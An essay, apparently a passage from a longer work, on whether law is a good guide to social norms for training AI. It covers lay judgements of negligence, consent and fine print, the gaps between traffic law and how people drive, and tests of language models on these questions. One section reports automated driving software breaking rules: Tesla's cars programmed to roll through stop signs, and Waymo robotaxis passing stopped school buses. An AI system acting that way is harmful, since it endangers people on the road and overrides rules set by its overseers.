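All this material is in English and mostly reflects life in North America. Only 137 workers wrote and labelled the rules. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) note in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* that all the annotators lived in the United States and that most rules had only one annotator.

Fifty workers labeled each of 400 rules in the collection, and one of their tasks was to estimate what share of people would agree with the rule. Galarnyk and colleagues measured how well these estimates matched using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was −0.032, so the workers agreed no more than chance would predict. People may well agree more about legal questions, such as whether theft is illegal, but one worker's estimate of a rule's popularity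 is a poor basis for giving widely shared norms more weight in a measure of coverage.

### Asking why people follow a norm

A better way to measure coverage is to ask why people follow a norm. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of norms, built for testing language models, that includes this question as one of six dimensions. The dimension, called "basis of adherence", records whether people follow a norm because of formal rules, such as laws or an organisation's policies, because they were socialised into it, or both. Classifying a large and varied sample of norms this way would separate those people follow at least partly because of formal rules, such as norms for driving, from those they follow only because of socialisation, such as norms about humming.

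Cheng and colleagues give four examples of norms and label them all informal. In Singapore, people address the eldest member of a household politely. In Sudan, guests arrive at gatherings close to the agreed time. In Chile, it is acceptable to be slightly late for social occasions but not for business meetings. Canadians don't bring up personal wealth, relationships or politics uninvited. The label is debatable for the Chilean example, because the taxonomy counts an organisation's rules as formal, and employers can discipline people who are repeatedly late for meetings. Cheng and colleagues chose the four examples to explain the taxonomy, so the examples can't show what proportion of norms are informal.

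Cheng and colleagues then tested three models on a larger set of norms from many countries, but left out the basis of adherence because it "requires a legal assessment" beyond the scope of their paper. That was reasonable, since someone would have had to search the law of every country in the set, and perhaps the policies of its employers and schools. The researchers who checked the questions about illegal activities had an easier task because their examples already looked like crimes, but they still needed 51 different laws or groups of laws.

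The test used 40 prompts for each norm. One language model picked out the norms relevant to a prompt, and another decided whether the reply had violated them. Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from 2025 or earlier, violated norms at average rates of 4% to 23%, depending on the model, the kind of norm and whether the prompt named the country. Violations were less common for Western countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China or South Korea. Cheng and colleagues call this a demonstration and say that human experts still need to check the automated judgements. The results don't separate out norms that also had a law behind them, so they can't show whether the models did better on those norms.

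The taxonomy also includes norms for how an AI system should talk to people, such as how deferential it should be. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that most lists of norms contain few of these. Legislators have also had little time to write any, so a measure of coverage based on older lists would miss these norms in both the lists and the law.

### How many grievances reach a court

Statutes cover theft whether or not anyone is caught, but court decisions cover only disputes that someone brings to court. Around 1980, the Civil Litigation Research Project at the University of Wisconsin tried to find out how often Americans did that. It surveyed about 5,000 households in five federal court districts about problems from the previous three years, generally ones involving at least $1,000. About 40% reported a grievance.

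Richard Miller and Austin Sarat tracked what happened to these grievances. Out of every 1,000 grievances, people complained to the other side about 718. The other side rejected all or part of the complaint in 449 cases. People consulted a lawyer about 103 and filed a lawsuit over 50. Most lawsuits settled, so even fewer grievances led to a judgment, and fewer still to a published one.

How often people went to court varied widely by subject, from 451 of every 1,000 grievances that arose after a divorce to eight of every 1,000 about discrimination. Former spouses often need a court to change an earlier order, but someone who suspects that a landlord turned them down because of their race can look for another flat. Legal text can therefore give a model plenty of material about some kinds of conflict and very little about others, for reasons unrelated to how much people care about them.

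The World Justice Project, which studies the rule of law, found a similar drop in a much larger survey of more than 100,000 people in 101 countries (*Global Insights on Access to Justice 2019*). In that survey, 49% had experienced at least one legal problem in the previous two years. Of those, 29% had sought advice, most often from friends or family, and 17% had taken the problem to a court or another third party to decide or mediate. The 17% figure isn't directly comparable with the American figure of 5%, because the survey defined problems differently and counted mediators and other authorities as well as courts.

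Both surveys asked only about problems that researchers already considered legal or potentially legal, not about friends who forget birthdays or colleagues who take credit for someone else's idea. If they had included such grievances, the share reaching a court would have been far below 5%. But low rates of litigation don't prove that law plays no part in everyday disputes. A complaint about a faulty washing machine may succeed because the shop knows how a court would rule. Mnookin and Kornhauser made a similar argument about divorce.

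### What legal silence means

Defenders of learning values from law can reply that the gaps in coverage are also informative. Where the law forbids nothing, people are free to choose, and leaving them free reflects a society's decision about what matters. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that, apart from a few liberties nobody can give up, a subject's liberties "depend on the silence of the law". Nay's remark that silence is useful information fits this tradition. A model could learn from that silence that much of life is outside the state's business.

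This is good guidance for an AI system deciding whether to refuse a request. People would find an assistant unbearable if it refused to help someone leave a choir because the other singers might be hurt. If millions of people used it, it could enforce conventional manners more thoroughly than gossip ever did. John Stuart Mill warned in *On Liberty* (1859) that prevailing opinion can be tyrannical, just as governments can. The view that legal alignment is only a lower bound is consistent with this guidance, since people remain free to choose how they act above a minimum standard.

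But people also ask AI systems for advice, and knowing that something is legally permitted helps much less with that. The slides by Forbes and colleagues list ratings for three ways of dealing with neighbours. Having an open and honest conversation is good, calling the police when you see a crime is expected, and calling the authorities because a neighbour is being rude is bad. The law permits all three, so a model with only this information could not help a user with a rude neighbour choose which to try first. Mill accepted this kind of gap between law and social judgement. He thought people were entitled to avoid someone whose conduct they disliked and to warn others about it, even when the law should leave that person alone.

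Legal permission carries some moral information. *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports that people judged the same behaviour as more wrong when told it was illegal. If people treat a ban as a sign that an act is wrong, they could reasonably treat the absence of a ban as a weak sign that the act isn't wrong.

A hypothetical example shows how weak a sign of social acceptance the law's silence can be. Suppose that people disapprove of 300 out of 1,000 everyday actions, and that the law forbids 50 of those 300 and nothing else. An action picked at random has a 30% chance of being one that people disapprove of. If the action is known to be legal, the chance falls only to 250 in 950, or about 26%. A model also couldn't tell from legality alone which 250 of the permitted actions are rude, disloyal or unkind. The law's silence would be stronger evidence if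 the law forbade most of what people disapprove of, but it would then be silent about far fewer actions.

Judges occasionally say what they think of conduct that the law permits. In *Buch v. Amory Manufacturing* (1898), the New Hampshire Supreme Court considered someone who sees a baby on a railway track and could easily save it but does nothing. The court wrote that such a person might justly be called "a ruthless savage and a moral monster", but would owe no damages. A model trained on that opinion would learn both the legal rule and the moral judgement.

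In the English case *Balfour v. Balfour* (1919), a husband working in Ceylon had promised his wife £30 a month while she stayed in England for her health. The marriage failed and she sued for the money. The Court of Appeal held that ordinary promises between husband and wife were not contracts, because the couple had not intended to involve the courts. Lord Justice Atkin feared that enforcing such promises would lead to far too many lawsuits. His point was that families have their own ways of dealing with broken promises, but he didn't describe them because he didn't need to in order to decide the case. A careless reader might conclude instead that a husband's promise means little.

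## Where written law differs from what people do and think right

Courts and legislatures have laid down detailed rules on careless driving, surgery and car loans, but not on promises between spouses. Where detailed rules exist, the remaining question is how accurately they reflect social norms. Researchers often test this by giving ordinary people the sort of case a court would decide and comparing their answers with legal doctrine.

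### What jurors count as careless

In 1947 Learned Hand, the judge who had held the tugs' owners responsible for their missing radios, put reasonable care into algebra. On his formula, a defendant who skipped a precaution was negligent if

$$B<PL$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of an accident without it, and $L$ the loss that the accident would cause. Gilles (2001), in *On Determining Negligence*, points out that American appeal courts typically interpret negligence in these cost-benefit terms, while trial judges typically tell jurors to apply the reasonable person standard and don't explain it.

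Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, tested what jurors do with so little guidance. He gave 99 Americans, recruited online, Delaware's standard jury instruction on negligence and asked them to decide four invented lawsuits. In one, a man was burned in a road accident that a chemical haulier could have prevented by buying trucks with reinforced sides. The stronger trucks would have saved society an expected $50,000, and they cost either an extra $25,000, which made them worth buying, or an extra $75,000, which did not. Participants also read that either 10% or 90% of companies in the same position would have bought them. Each participant saw all four combinations of cost and percentage, one per lawsuit. Jaeger combined their verdicts and confidence into a 21-point scale, on which higher numbers meant more negligent.

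Ratings depended strongly on how common the precaution was. The average was 15.25 when 90% of others would have taken it and 10.27 when only 10% would have, a gap of 4.98 points. Whether the precaution was worth its cost changed the average by about 1.1 points, from 12.20 to 13.31, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants also found the defendant negligent more often when the precaution was common (77% of cases) than when it was rare (49%).

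Commonness may have affected the ratings more than cost did only because 10% against 90% is a more striking contrast than $25,000 against $75,000. Jaeger therefore repeated the experiment with 111 people and a much wider cost gap, so that a precaution cost either a ninth of the expected loss or nine times that loss. Commonness still changed the ratings by about three points, and cost still had no detectable effect.

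Jaeger's findings conflict less with the doctrine on custom than they may seem to, because courts treat custom as evidence that they can overrule, and the participants didn't treat it as conclusive either. In the first experiment, 42% found the defendant negligent even when hardly anyone else would have taken the precaution and it cost more than it was worth. The findings conflict more sharply with Hand's formula, since only five of the 99 participants gave verdicts that followed cost alone, while 19 followed commonness alone. Arbel found that language models given such cases also put common practice ahead of cost.

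In later experiments, however, Jaeger found that cost did influence ordinary people's judgements somewhat, though the probability of harm influenced them more than anything else in the formula. Tobia (2018) asked people for the average, ideal and reasonable amounts of various things, and found that the reasonable amount tended to fall between the other two. So neither a record of what people do nor a statement of what they should do would predict lay verdicts by itself. Real jurors also have a harder task than Jaeger's participants, since nobody tells them what share of companies would have bought the better truck.

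### Consent obtained by a lie

American courts have held for more than a century that consent obtained by fraud is not consent. In 1888 a New York court applied this principle to John De Leon, who had persuaded a young woman to board a steamship to Panama by promising her a job as a governess. He intended to make her work in a brothel. The court treated her agreement as if she had never given it and upheld De Leon's kidnapping conviction.

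In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) found that most Americans do not share the law's view of consent. She wrote short stories in which one person lies to another about something the other has called a deal-breaker, and asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how far the deceived person had consented. In one story, Marvin would refuse ankle surgery if he had to pay for it himself. His surgeon knows that Marvin's insurance won't cover the operation but tells him it will, and Marvin agrees. Legally, Marvin has not consented, but the average rating was 67 and the most common answer was 100.

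Ratings were higher for other stories. They averaged 73 for homebuyers whose seller had lied about termites and for a volunteer whom a scientist had misled about the purpose of a study, and 82 for a man who let police search his flat for drugs when they were really looking for guns. The pattern held in a national sample.

People still thought the liars had done wrong. In a story about a man who hides his marriage from a woman who refuses to sleep with married men, the average rating for consent was 77, and the average rating for how wrongly he had behaved was 85. Most people also agreed with the law that threats and incapacity make consent invalid. To explain these judgments, *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2021) proposes that, for laypeople, valid consent depends on whether someone has the capacity to make an autonomous decision, not on whether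 they exercised it. Marvin is a competent adult, so on this account his consent is valid even though the surgeon made sure he was badly informed.

Some older legal text is closer to lay opinion than the modern principle is. Judges once held that a lie cancelled consent if it was about the act itself, such as calling a sexual touching a medical examination, but not if it was about a side matter that made the act more attractive. Scholars have attacked this distinction for decades, but Sommers found that ordinary people draw a very similar one. It is hard to say exactly which lies they think concern the essence of an act. In *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) tried two tests based on how people describe actions, and only one predicted their judgements about consent.

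Sommers warns that a survey of public opinion doesn't settle what the law should be. The rule about surgery exists to protect patients from surgeons like Marvin's, and it shouldn't be dropped just because many patients would think they had agreed.

### The fine print

People who think deceived patients have consented also think deceived customers have. In *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019) used a story based on a Federal Trade Commission case against an American car-loan company. A salesman tells William that a payment plan has no fees. William signs without reading the terms, which impose a fee of $2.99 on every payment. The researchers presented the story to 57 laypeople and to 57 students and alumni of Harvard and Yale law schools.

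| Statement about William | Laypeople who agreed | Legally trained people who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A court would probably make him pay | 84% | 51% |
| He consented to the fees | 62% | 38% |
| It is fair to make him pay | 32% | 21% |

A buyer can generally cancel a contract that a seller obtained by lying, and in the real case the company refunded $1.5 million. The law was therefore fairly close to what these laypeople thought fair, but they mistakenly expected it to be harsher. About half of the legally trained group, most of whom were still students, made the same mistake. The two groups' judgments of fairness did not differ significantly.

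The mistake could easily cost people money. In a second study, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers asked 100 laypeople what they would do in William's position. When the contract included the fee, in a clause that William never read and a court would probably refuse to enforce, 73% said they would just pay, and 10% mentioned legal action. When the salesman told the same lie but the contract included no fee, only 15% said they would pay, and 57% mentioned legal action. The loan was imaginary, and people who had really lost several hundred dollars might have fought harder.

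Furth-Matzkin and Sommers also told people about the laws against deceptive selling. This changed many answers, but some people still thought that whatever the contract contained was final. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers call such people "intuitive contract formalists". *Intuitive Formalism in Contract* (2015) suggests that the intuition comes from most people's daily experience of contract law, which consists of signing paperwork. In *Fine Print Subservience* (2019), a review that otherwise admires the study, Ben-Shahar sees no point in trying to fix the problem by informing people. He thinks the study shows that it is futile to hope customers will read their contracts and rebel.

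### Guessing at the law

If people knew the law and broadly obeyed it, a statute would be decent evidence of how they behave. In *The Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law*, Darley, Robinson and Carlsmith (2001) tested whether people in states with unusual criminal laws knew those laws. They surveyed 203 employees of public universities in Wisconsin, Texas, North Dakota and South Dakota. Everyone read the same four stories, gave their own view of the right punishment, and then estimated what their state would do.

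| Conduct in the story | State with an unusual law | The law there at the time | Residents who expected punishment | Residents of the other states who expected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking past an unconscious mugging victim | Wisconsin | A crime | 36% | 39% |
| Not reporting where an old friend wanted for a felony is | South Dakota | A crime | 80% | 76% |
| Killing an attacker when it was safe to drive away | North Dakota and Wisconsin | A crime | 79% | 71% |
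| Shooting a fleeing burglar to recover property | Texas | Not a crime | 49% | 77% |

In the first three stories, residents of the states with unusual laws answered much like everyone else. The punishment people themselves favoured did predict their estimates, so they seem to have assumed that their legislature agreed with them. More education and longer residence did little to improve their answers, and the sample was better educated than the public.

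Texans did differ from the others. But they were also more lenient in their own opinions, so they may have guessed the law correctly by assuming it matched those opinions. Darley and colleagues think that Texan attitudes came before the statute and shaped it. If so, the statute is an accurate record of a local norm, but people didn't learn the norm from it.

Mistaken beliefs about dismissal from work are just as widespread. In nearly every American state, an employer needs no good reason to fire someone who has no fixed contract. Estlund (2002), in *How Wrong Are Employees About Their Rights?*, cites an 1884 Tennessee decision that allowed dismissal "for cause or for no cause, or even for bad cause". Statutes and court decisions have since forbidden some bad reasons, such as race, and a Montana statute limits dismissal more generally.

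In *Bargaining with Imperfect Information*, the law professor Pauline Kim reported a survey of 337 people who were claiming unemployment benefits in and around St Louis in 1996. Of these, 89% thought it was illegal to fire someone out of personal dislike, and 82% thought it was illegal to fire someone to hire a cheaper replacement. Both were legal in Missouri. Kim then told them to suppose that the company's manual reserved the right to fire anyone at any time, with or without cause. Even so, 63% thought the company could not lawfully fire a worker to save on wages.

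Darley and colleagues would explain this by saying that workers project their wishes onto the law, since many think it ought to require a good reason. Two-thirds supported such a law in a 2022 YouGov poll of 1,849 American workers and job-seekers, described in *Fired with No Reason, No Warning, No Severance* (2022) by NELP, which campaigns for one. But projection can't explain the findings on fine print, where people expected the courts to enforce a fee that most of them would not call fair.

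Estlund suggests another explanation, that employers create the belief by usually acting as if they had to justify a dismissal. Workers see managers build a case against someone before firing them, and conclude that the law requires it. The same explanation could cover customers, who see companies insist on the written terms and usually get their way. In both cases, people would be inferring the law partly from practice. Nobody has tested the two explanations against each other across these subjects, and both may be true.

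The mistake matters to anyone who treats a contract's silence as evidence of what people want. Defenders of the dismissal rule argue that workers who wanted more job security would have bargained for it. Kim replies that workers who think they already have protection won't ask for it.

### Speed limits and stop signs

The gap between rule and practice can be measured precisely for driving, because a speed limit is a number and roadside sensors record how fast people drive. Britain's Department for Transport publishes speeds recorded where drivers are free to choose their own speed. In 2023, about 45% of cars at these sites exceeded the limit on motorways and about 44% did on roads with a 30 mph limit, but only about 10% did on single-carriageway roads with a 60 mph limit. Limits set under the same body of law therefore describe behaviour quite well on those single-carriageway roads but badly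 on motorways.

British police chiefs' guidance suggests that officers should normally act only when a driver exceeds the limit by 10% plus 2 mph, which makes 35 mph the working threshold in a 30 mph zone. American engineers have long based many limits on the speed that 85% of drivers stay within, so about 15% of drivers on those roads were already over the limit when it took effect. Thomas (2024) argues that a duty to enforce the law can't sensibly mean enforcing every law on every occasion, so these gaps don't mean that the state has failed in that duty.

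But the custom of speeding does harm. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counted 11,775 deaths in crashes that involved speeding in 2023, 29% of all road deaths. A car that copied ordinary drivers would also copy their speeding.

Engineers who build automated cars have to choose between following the written law and driving as people do. In 2014 the lead software engineer of Google's project, which later became Waymo, told Reuters that its cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph, because a car moving much slower than the traffic around it can be dangerous. Tesla made a similar choice about stop signs, which American drivers routinely roll through at a crawl when the junction is empty. In 2020 it gave its "Full Self-Driving" test software an option to do the same at up to 5.6 mph if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility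 was good, and the speed limit on every road into the junction was 30 mph or less.

These conditions fairly describe when a considerate driver thinks a rolling stop is acceptable. But the rolling stops were illegal, and after NHTSA raised the matter, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in early 2022 and disabled the feature with a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

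The regulator had good reasons to be stricter with Tesla than police usually are with drivers. Police tolerance of rolling stops is a favour, like the grain buyer's patience with late deliveries, and nobody can claim it as a right. A driver who rolls through a junction decides only for that occasion and takes the blame if they hit a child who runs out. Tesla had programmed the decision in advance for tens of thousands of cars, and its software might not have detected the child. An informal exception that works because people use it with discretion may not work once a company tries to specify it.

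Self-driving cars are still under pressure to drive as local people do. Late in 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Waymo's robotaxis had become noticeably pushier in San Francisco. Waymo said it had made them more assertive because timid cars disrupted busy traffic. That September, police in nearby San Bruno had stopped an empty Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver. A California law allowed officers to send the manufacturer a notice of the violation instead, starting in July 2026. Tesla released a faster driving profile called "Mad Max" in October 2025, and NHTSA asked the company for information about it.

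A driver who edges forward to claim a turn at a crowded four-way stop can be acting legally while following a custom that the traffic code barely describes. A robotaxi that never edged forward might wait a very long time. Robotaxis have also failed in situations where written law and local norms agree, such as passing stopped school buses. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo recalled its software that December, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in January 2026.

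For automated driving, the written rule works well as a default, and Kolt and colleagues are right in their survey that some departures from it are worth keeping. But we can't identify those departures from traffic counts, which show that nearly half of drivers speed on motorways but don't distinguish drivers keeping pace with heavy traffic from those running late.

### Agreement about serious crimes

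The examples so far may overstate the gap between the law and what people do and think right, because researchers tend to choose subjects on which they expect a mismatch. Darley and colleagues, for example, deliberately left out murder, explaining that everyone knows it is a crime because nobody can imagine a criminal code that allowed it.

Paul Robinson, one of Darley's co-authors, and the psychologist Robert Kurzban studied this common ground in 2007. They asked 64 people to rank 24 short descriptions of crimes by how much punishment each deserved. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's $W$, was 0.95, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (everyone gives the same order). In an online version with 246 people, it was 0.88. The crimes were mostly violence, theft and fraud, and people of different backgrounds ranked them in much the same way.

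Their ranking also largely matches the criminal law's, which puts killing above wounding and robbery above shoplifting. In a 1995 book, Robinson and Darley compared lay opinion with the Model Penal Code, a template published in 1962 that most American states have adopted at least in part. They found broad agreement on serious wrongs but also some consistent differences. For example, the Code generally punishes an attempted crime about as severely as a completed one, while laypeople wanted a much lighter sentence when the attempt failed.

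Legislators have a practical reason to keep written law close to what people think is right. Bowers and Robinson describe research suggesting that a justice system gains moral credibility if its punishments follow the public's sense of justice, and that this credibility makes people more willing to obey the law.

The best-known critics, Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman, replied in 2010 that the agreement depends on how simple the stories are. Nearly everyone condemns a man who kills a stranger for money, but people disagree about whether a frightened householder acted in self-defence, or whether a woman's silence meant she agreed to sex. Their answers in such cases, which are also the ones that go to trial, tend to follow their cultural and political commitments. Robinson and Kurzban themselves found less agreement about conduct such as drug use and prostitution. People who rank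 crimes the same way can also disagree about how much to punish them. Two people may both consider robbery worse than theft, while one favours a year in prison for robbery and the other favours ten.

The critics are right about hard cases, but most of the finding still holds. Criminal codes treat robbery as worse than shoplifting, and nearly everyone agrees. The codes are much less reliable on whether to report an old friend to the police. Failing to do so was a crime in only one of the four states, but most people in each state thought it was a crime.

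### Laws meant to change norms

A difference between law and practice is sometimes the reason for passing the law. In 1983 about 14% of Americans wore seat belts. New York became the first state to require them in 1984, and other states followed. By 2024 about 91% of people in front seats wore them, though publicity campaigns and warning chimes also contributed to the increase. A researcher who compared New York's statute with local habits in 1984 would have rated it a very inaccurate description of how people behaved, and an AI that learned from those habits would have treated riding without a seat belt as normal.

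As with smoking bans, part of the effect may come from the announcement itself. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, describes an experiment by Eisenberg and Engel in which participants did significantly less of an activity that put others at risk once the experimenters announced how much of it was socially desirable, before there was any sanction for exceeding that level.

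Everyone in a laboratory experiment hears the announcement, but few people seem to have heard of Wisconsin's norm-changing law requiring people to help a crime victim. On average, Wisconsin residents favoured almost the same punishment as people elsewhere for a man who walked past a victim. The law might have had more influence if the police had enforced it as visibly as they enforced seat belt rules.

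Readers can't easily tell from a statute's wording whether legislators are ahead of public behaviour or behind it. New York made adultery a crime in 1907 and did not repeal the law until 2024, by which time prosecutions had been rare for decades. In 1984 the adultery law and the state's new seat belt law were both on the books, and many New Yorkers were ignoring each.

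## What a model taught mainly from legal text would get wrong

A model trained only on New York's statutes in 1984 would have treated the outdated adultery law and the new seat belt law alike. Ellickson's study of Shasta County makes such mistakes easier to see because it covers a single case, recording both the law on stray cattle and what residents did when cattle strayed.

### A neighbour's cattle have eaten your hay

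Suppose a woman in Oak Run, where the range is open, stacks seven tons of hay on an unfenced part of her land, and a neighbour's cattle eat it. She asks a model what to do. The table compares the answers that California's statutes and court decisions supported in the 1980s with those a typical resident would have given. The legal answers are a prediction of what a model trained mainly on law would write, not the result of a test.

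| Her question | Answer from statutes and cases | Answer from a typical resident | Fault in the legal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should I do first? | Find out whether the land is open or closed range and whether a lawful fence encloses it | Telephone the owner and help him round up the animals | Omission |
| Is he responsible? | Generally not, in open range without a lawful fence | Yes, in any kind of range | Distortion |
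| What can I ask for? | Money, if he meant the cattle to come in | Replacement hay, or a favour later | Misplaced emphasis |
| What if it keeps happening? | Sue, and ask for an injunction where the law gives you a claim | Tell the other neighbours, then perhaps the county supervisor | Misplaced emphasis |
| What kind of fence is good enough? | Three tight strands of barbed wire | At least four strands | Distortion |
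| May I shoot the cattle? | No, it is a crime | Perhaps, after a warning | Distortion, but the law is the better guide |

The model would leave out the most useful advice, which is to phone the cattle's owner. It would probably also ask the wrong questions, the ones a lawyer needs answered about the fence and the range map. A neighbour would ask whose cattle they were, how long the landowner had known him and whether he had ever helped her with water, because those facts affect whether she should let the matter go.

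The model's answer about who is responsible would be legally correct but would poorly reflect what local people think. If the cattle's owner asked the same model, he would get the correct answer that he probably owed nothing. If he repeated this to his neighbour, he would lose the good opinion of people he depended on.

The law does provide the remedies in the legal answers. In closed range, a victim could even hold the cattle as security for her losses. But in most years nobody in the county sued over stray cattle, and a model that listed these remedies first would make a lawsuit look like the normal next step.

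The model could also get the law wrong. Since 1915 most of California has held cattle owners strictly liable, and Shasta was one of six northern counties the legislature exempted. A model that had seen thousands of negligence cases and few about cattle might apply the wrong rule, as lawyers and insurance adjusters in the county did.

The legal answers still have some value. Larry Brennan, whose loss is the model for this example, had a strong legal claim and didn't know it. Another resident found that mountain cattle had got into the site where he was building a house, broken the windows and fouled the creek. Someone in that position might reasonably want to hear about injunctions before hearing about favours.

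Legal text includes legal commentary, and Ellickson published his findings in the *Stanford Law Review*. If a model were trained on law reviews, its training data would therefore include the residents' answers too, and it might well repeat them if the question mentioned Shasta County. It would have less to draw on for disputes that no law professor had studied, such as most quarrels over household appliances.

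### Models trained on government documents

The nearest thing to a test of this prediction exists because of copyright. American copyright law doesn't protect the federal government's own works, so developers who want to avoid copyright disputes end up collecting a lot of official text. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) presents one such collection. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which introduces a larger and more varied collection of openly licensed text, reports that KL3M consists almost entirely of government documents because its creators also rejected the licence Wikipedia uses.

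The Common Pile researchers trained identical small models on KL3M and several other collections. Each had 1.7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 28 billion tokens. Two of the tests are especially relevant here. Social IQa consists of questions about motives and reactions in everyday situations. In one question, someone has spilled the food she cooked all over the floor, and the model has to choose whether she will want to taste it, mop up or run around in the mess. In HellaSwag, the model has to choose the most plausible continuation of a description, often of an everyday activity.

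| Training text | Social IQa | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| KL3M (government documents) | 38.0% | 29.9% |
| Comma (the Common Pile, filtered and reweighted) | 39.4% | 39.9% |
| The Pile (an older, mixed collection) | 38.2% | 35.8% |
| FineWeb (filtered web pages) | 40.3% | 48.2% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 25.0% |

On HellaSwag, the KL3M model did only slightly better than guessing, while the model trained on web pages did far better. One would expect this if official documents rarely describe people cooking or playing sport. The researchers explain the weakness of their own Comma model by citing earlier work showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports. The same explanation should apply at least as strongly to KL3M.

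The gap on Social IQa is much smaller. KL3M came within 0.2 points of the Pile, and every model in the comparison scored between 37.7% and 40.3%. Models this small can hardly do the task, so the test could show little about their training text. On a test with one or two thousand questions, chance alone could produce a gap of a point or two.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each large source in the Common Pile, including the archive of American court decisions, then gave more weight to the sources that produced better models. In the final mix they repeated the web pages six times, used the court decisions once and included only a quarter of the text from the US Government Publishing Office. That suggests official text was not the best training material, but they based the weights on general performance across seven tests, which included science questions.

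Comma is poor evidence about legal text because court decisions, regulations, parliamentary debates and federal publications make up only about 4% of its training mix, while a single collection of scientific papers makes up 27%. The larger version of Comma, with 7 billion parameters, shows that avoiding copyrighted text needn't harm social reasoning. After training on a trillion tokens, it scored 50.8% on Social IQa, slightly above five models of similar size and training budget, which scored between 46.9% and 50.3%. It still had the lowest HellaSwag score of the six. One possible reason for the difference is that 13% of its mix came from Stack Exchange, whose question-and-answer sites include ones on parenting, the workplace and interpersonal skills.

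### Adding law to a general model

Another way to study the effect of legal text is to train a general model further on law. Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) did this in *SaulLM-7B* with Mistral 7B, an openly available model. They gathered 94 billion tokens of court opinions, statutes, company filings, patents and other legal material, and kept 30 billion after removing duplicates and errors. Some of the most common ten-word phrases in the remaining text, such as "rejected under 35 U.S.C. 103 as being unpatentable over", came from rejections of patent applications.

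Training on new material can make a model lose abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To reduce this risk, Colombo and colleagues added general text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and the programming site GitHub. This text made up about 2% of the mix. They also included collections of general instructions and conversations.

If legal training crowds out knowledge of ordinary life, comparing Mistral before and after that training should show it. But the researchers were building a tool for lawyers, so they planned their evaluation around legal documents and legal questions. Improvement on those wouldn't show whether the model's advice about neighbours had got better, got worse or stayed the same.

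None of these projects isolates social norms. Social IQa comes closest, but a model can predict that someone will mop up a mess without information about whether a guest ought to help. A proper test would start with several copies of one capable model and train each on a different kind of text, such as court decisions or advice columns, in equal amounts. It would then test them all on norms like those in *Social Chemistry 101*, separating the norms backed by law from those that aren't.

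### How models trained on broader text judge carelessness

Arbel tested whether models trained on all kinds of text give the answers that legal doctrine teaches or those that laypeople give. He repeated three experiments on human judgement, using commercial and openly available models. He asked each question in a new session so that a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. In half of the trials, he also asked the model to answer as a particular person, such as Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old homeowner with a high-school education who leans Democrat.

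For negligence, Arbel reused Jaeger's four invented lawsuits. Jaeger's participants had cared much more about how common a precaution was than about whether it was worth its cost. Arbel planned 5,544 trials with seven models, and all but 15 produced usable answers. The table shows how much each factor changed the ratings on Jaeger's 21-point scale.

| | Effect of a precaution being common | Effect of its being worth the cost |
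|---|---|---|
| Jaeger's participants | 4.98 | 1.11 |
| Models with personas | 9.71 | 4.41 |
| Models without personas | 8.50 | 6.75 |

When given personas, every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro (six of the seven) gave more weight to common practice than to cost, as Jaeger's participants had. Arbel concludes that the models learned from how people discuss carelessness, since legal textbooks teach that cost should matter and custom is only evidence.

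The models were still much more sensitive to cost than people were. Arbel suggests they may have learned this from legal doctrine. Alternatively, he suggests, ordinary people may care about cost too, and Jaeger's experiment was too small to detect it. He recommends repeating the experiment with more people. Jaeger's follow-up experiments provide mixed evidence.

In Arbel's figures, models with personas roughly doubled the human effect of common practice, so they may exaggerate every effect. As a rough check, dividing their cost effect by the same factor gives about 2.3 points, which is within the range consistent with Jaeger's data (−0.35 to 2.56), so the small-sample explanation could be right. Without personas, the same adjustment gives about 4 points, well outside that range, so something else must be contributing. Doctrine is a plausible candidate. Another is arithmetic, since a model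 needs no legal training to compare a $25,000 precaution with a $50,000 saving and conclude that the precaution was worthwhile.

The difference matters because people normally use AI assistants without asking them to answer as a persona such as Mary Alvarez. In their default style, the models gave cost almost as much weight as common practice. Asking for an ordinary person's view moved their answers closer to the lay pattern.

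### Consent and fine print

The second experiment came from Sommers's work on consent. A customer buys something only to earn reward points and plans to give the item to charity. In one version, the clerk says the item is a bicycle when it is a camera. In the other, the clerk describes the item correctly but lies about the points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they also thought he had consented more when told that lie. Of the eight models Arbel tested, seven matched people on which customer consented more, and seven matched them on which lie mattered more.

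On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave the customer who was lied to about points an average consent rating of 4.72, while the models with personas gave him 2.42. The models reproduced the lay pattern, but their rating was closer to the legal view that he hadn't really consented at all. Arbel speculates that the developers' safety training made the models cautious about consent.

The third experiment used William and the hidden $2.99 fee. All eight models rated the fee highest on enforceability, lower on consent and lowest on fairness. Arbel treats this order as typical of laypeople, but the law students and alumni in the original study gave the same order, so it can't show which group the models resemble. The models' average ratings are more informative. By that measure, five of the eight came closer to the laypeople and three to the legally trained group, a split that chance could easily produce.

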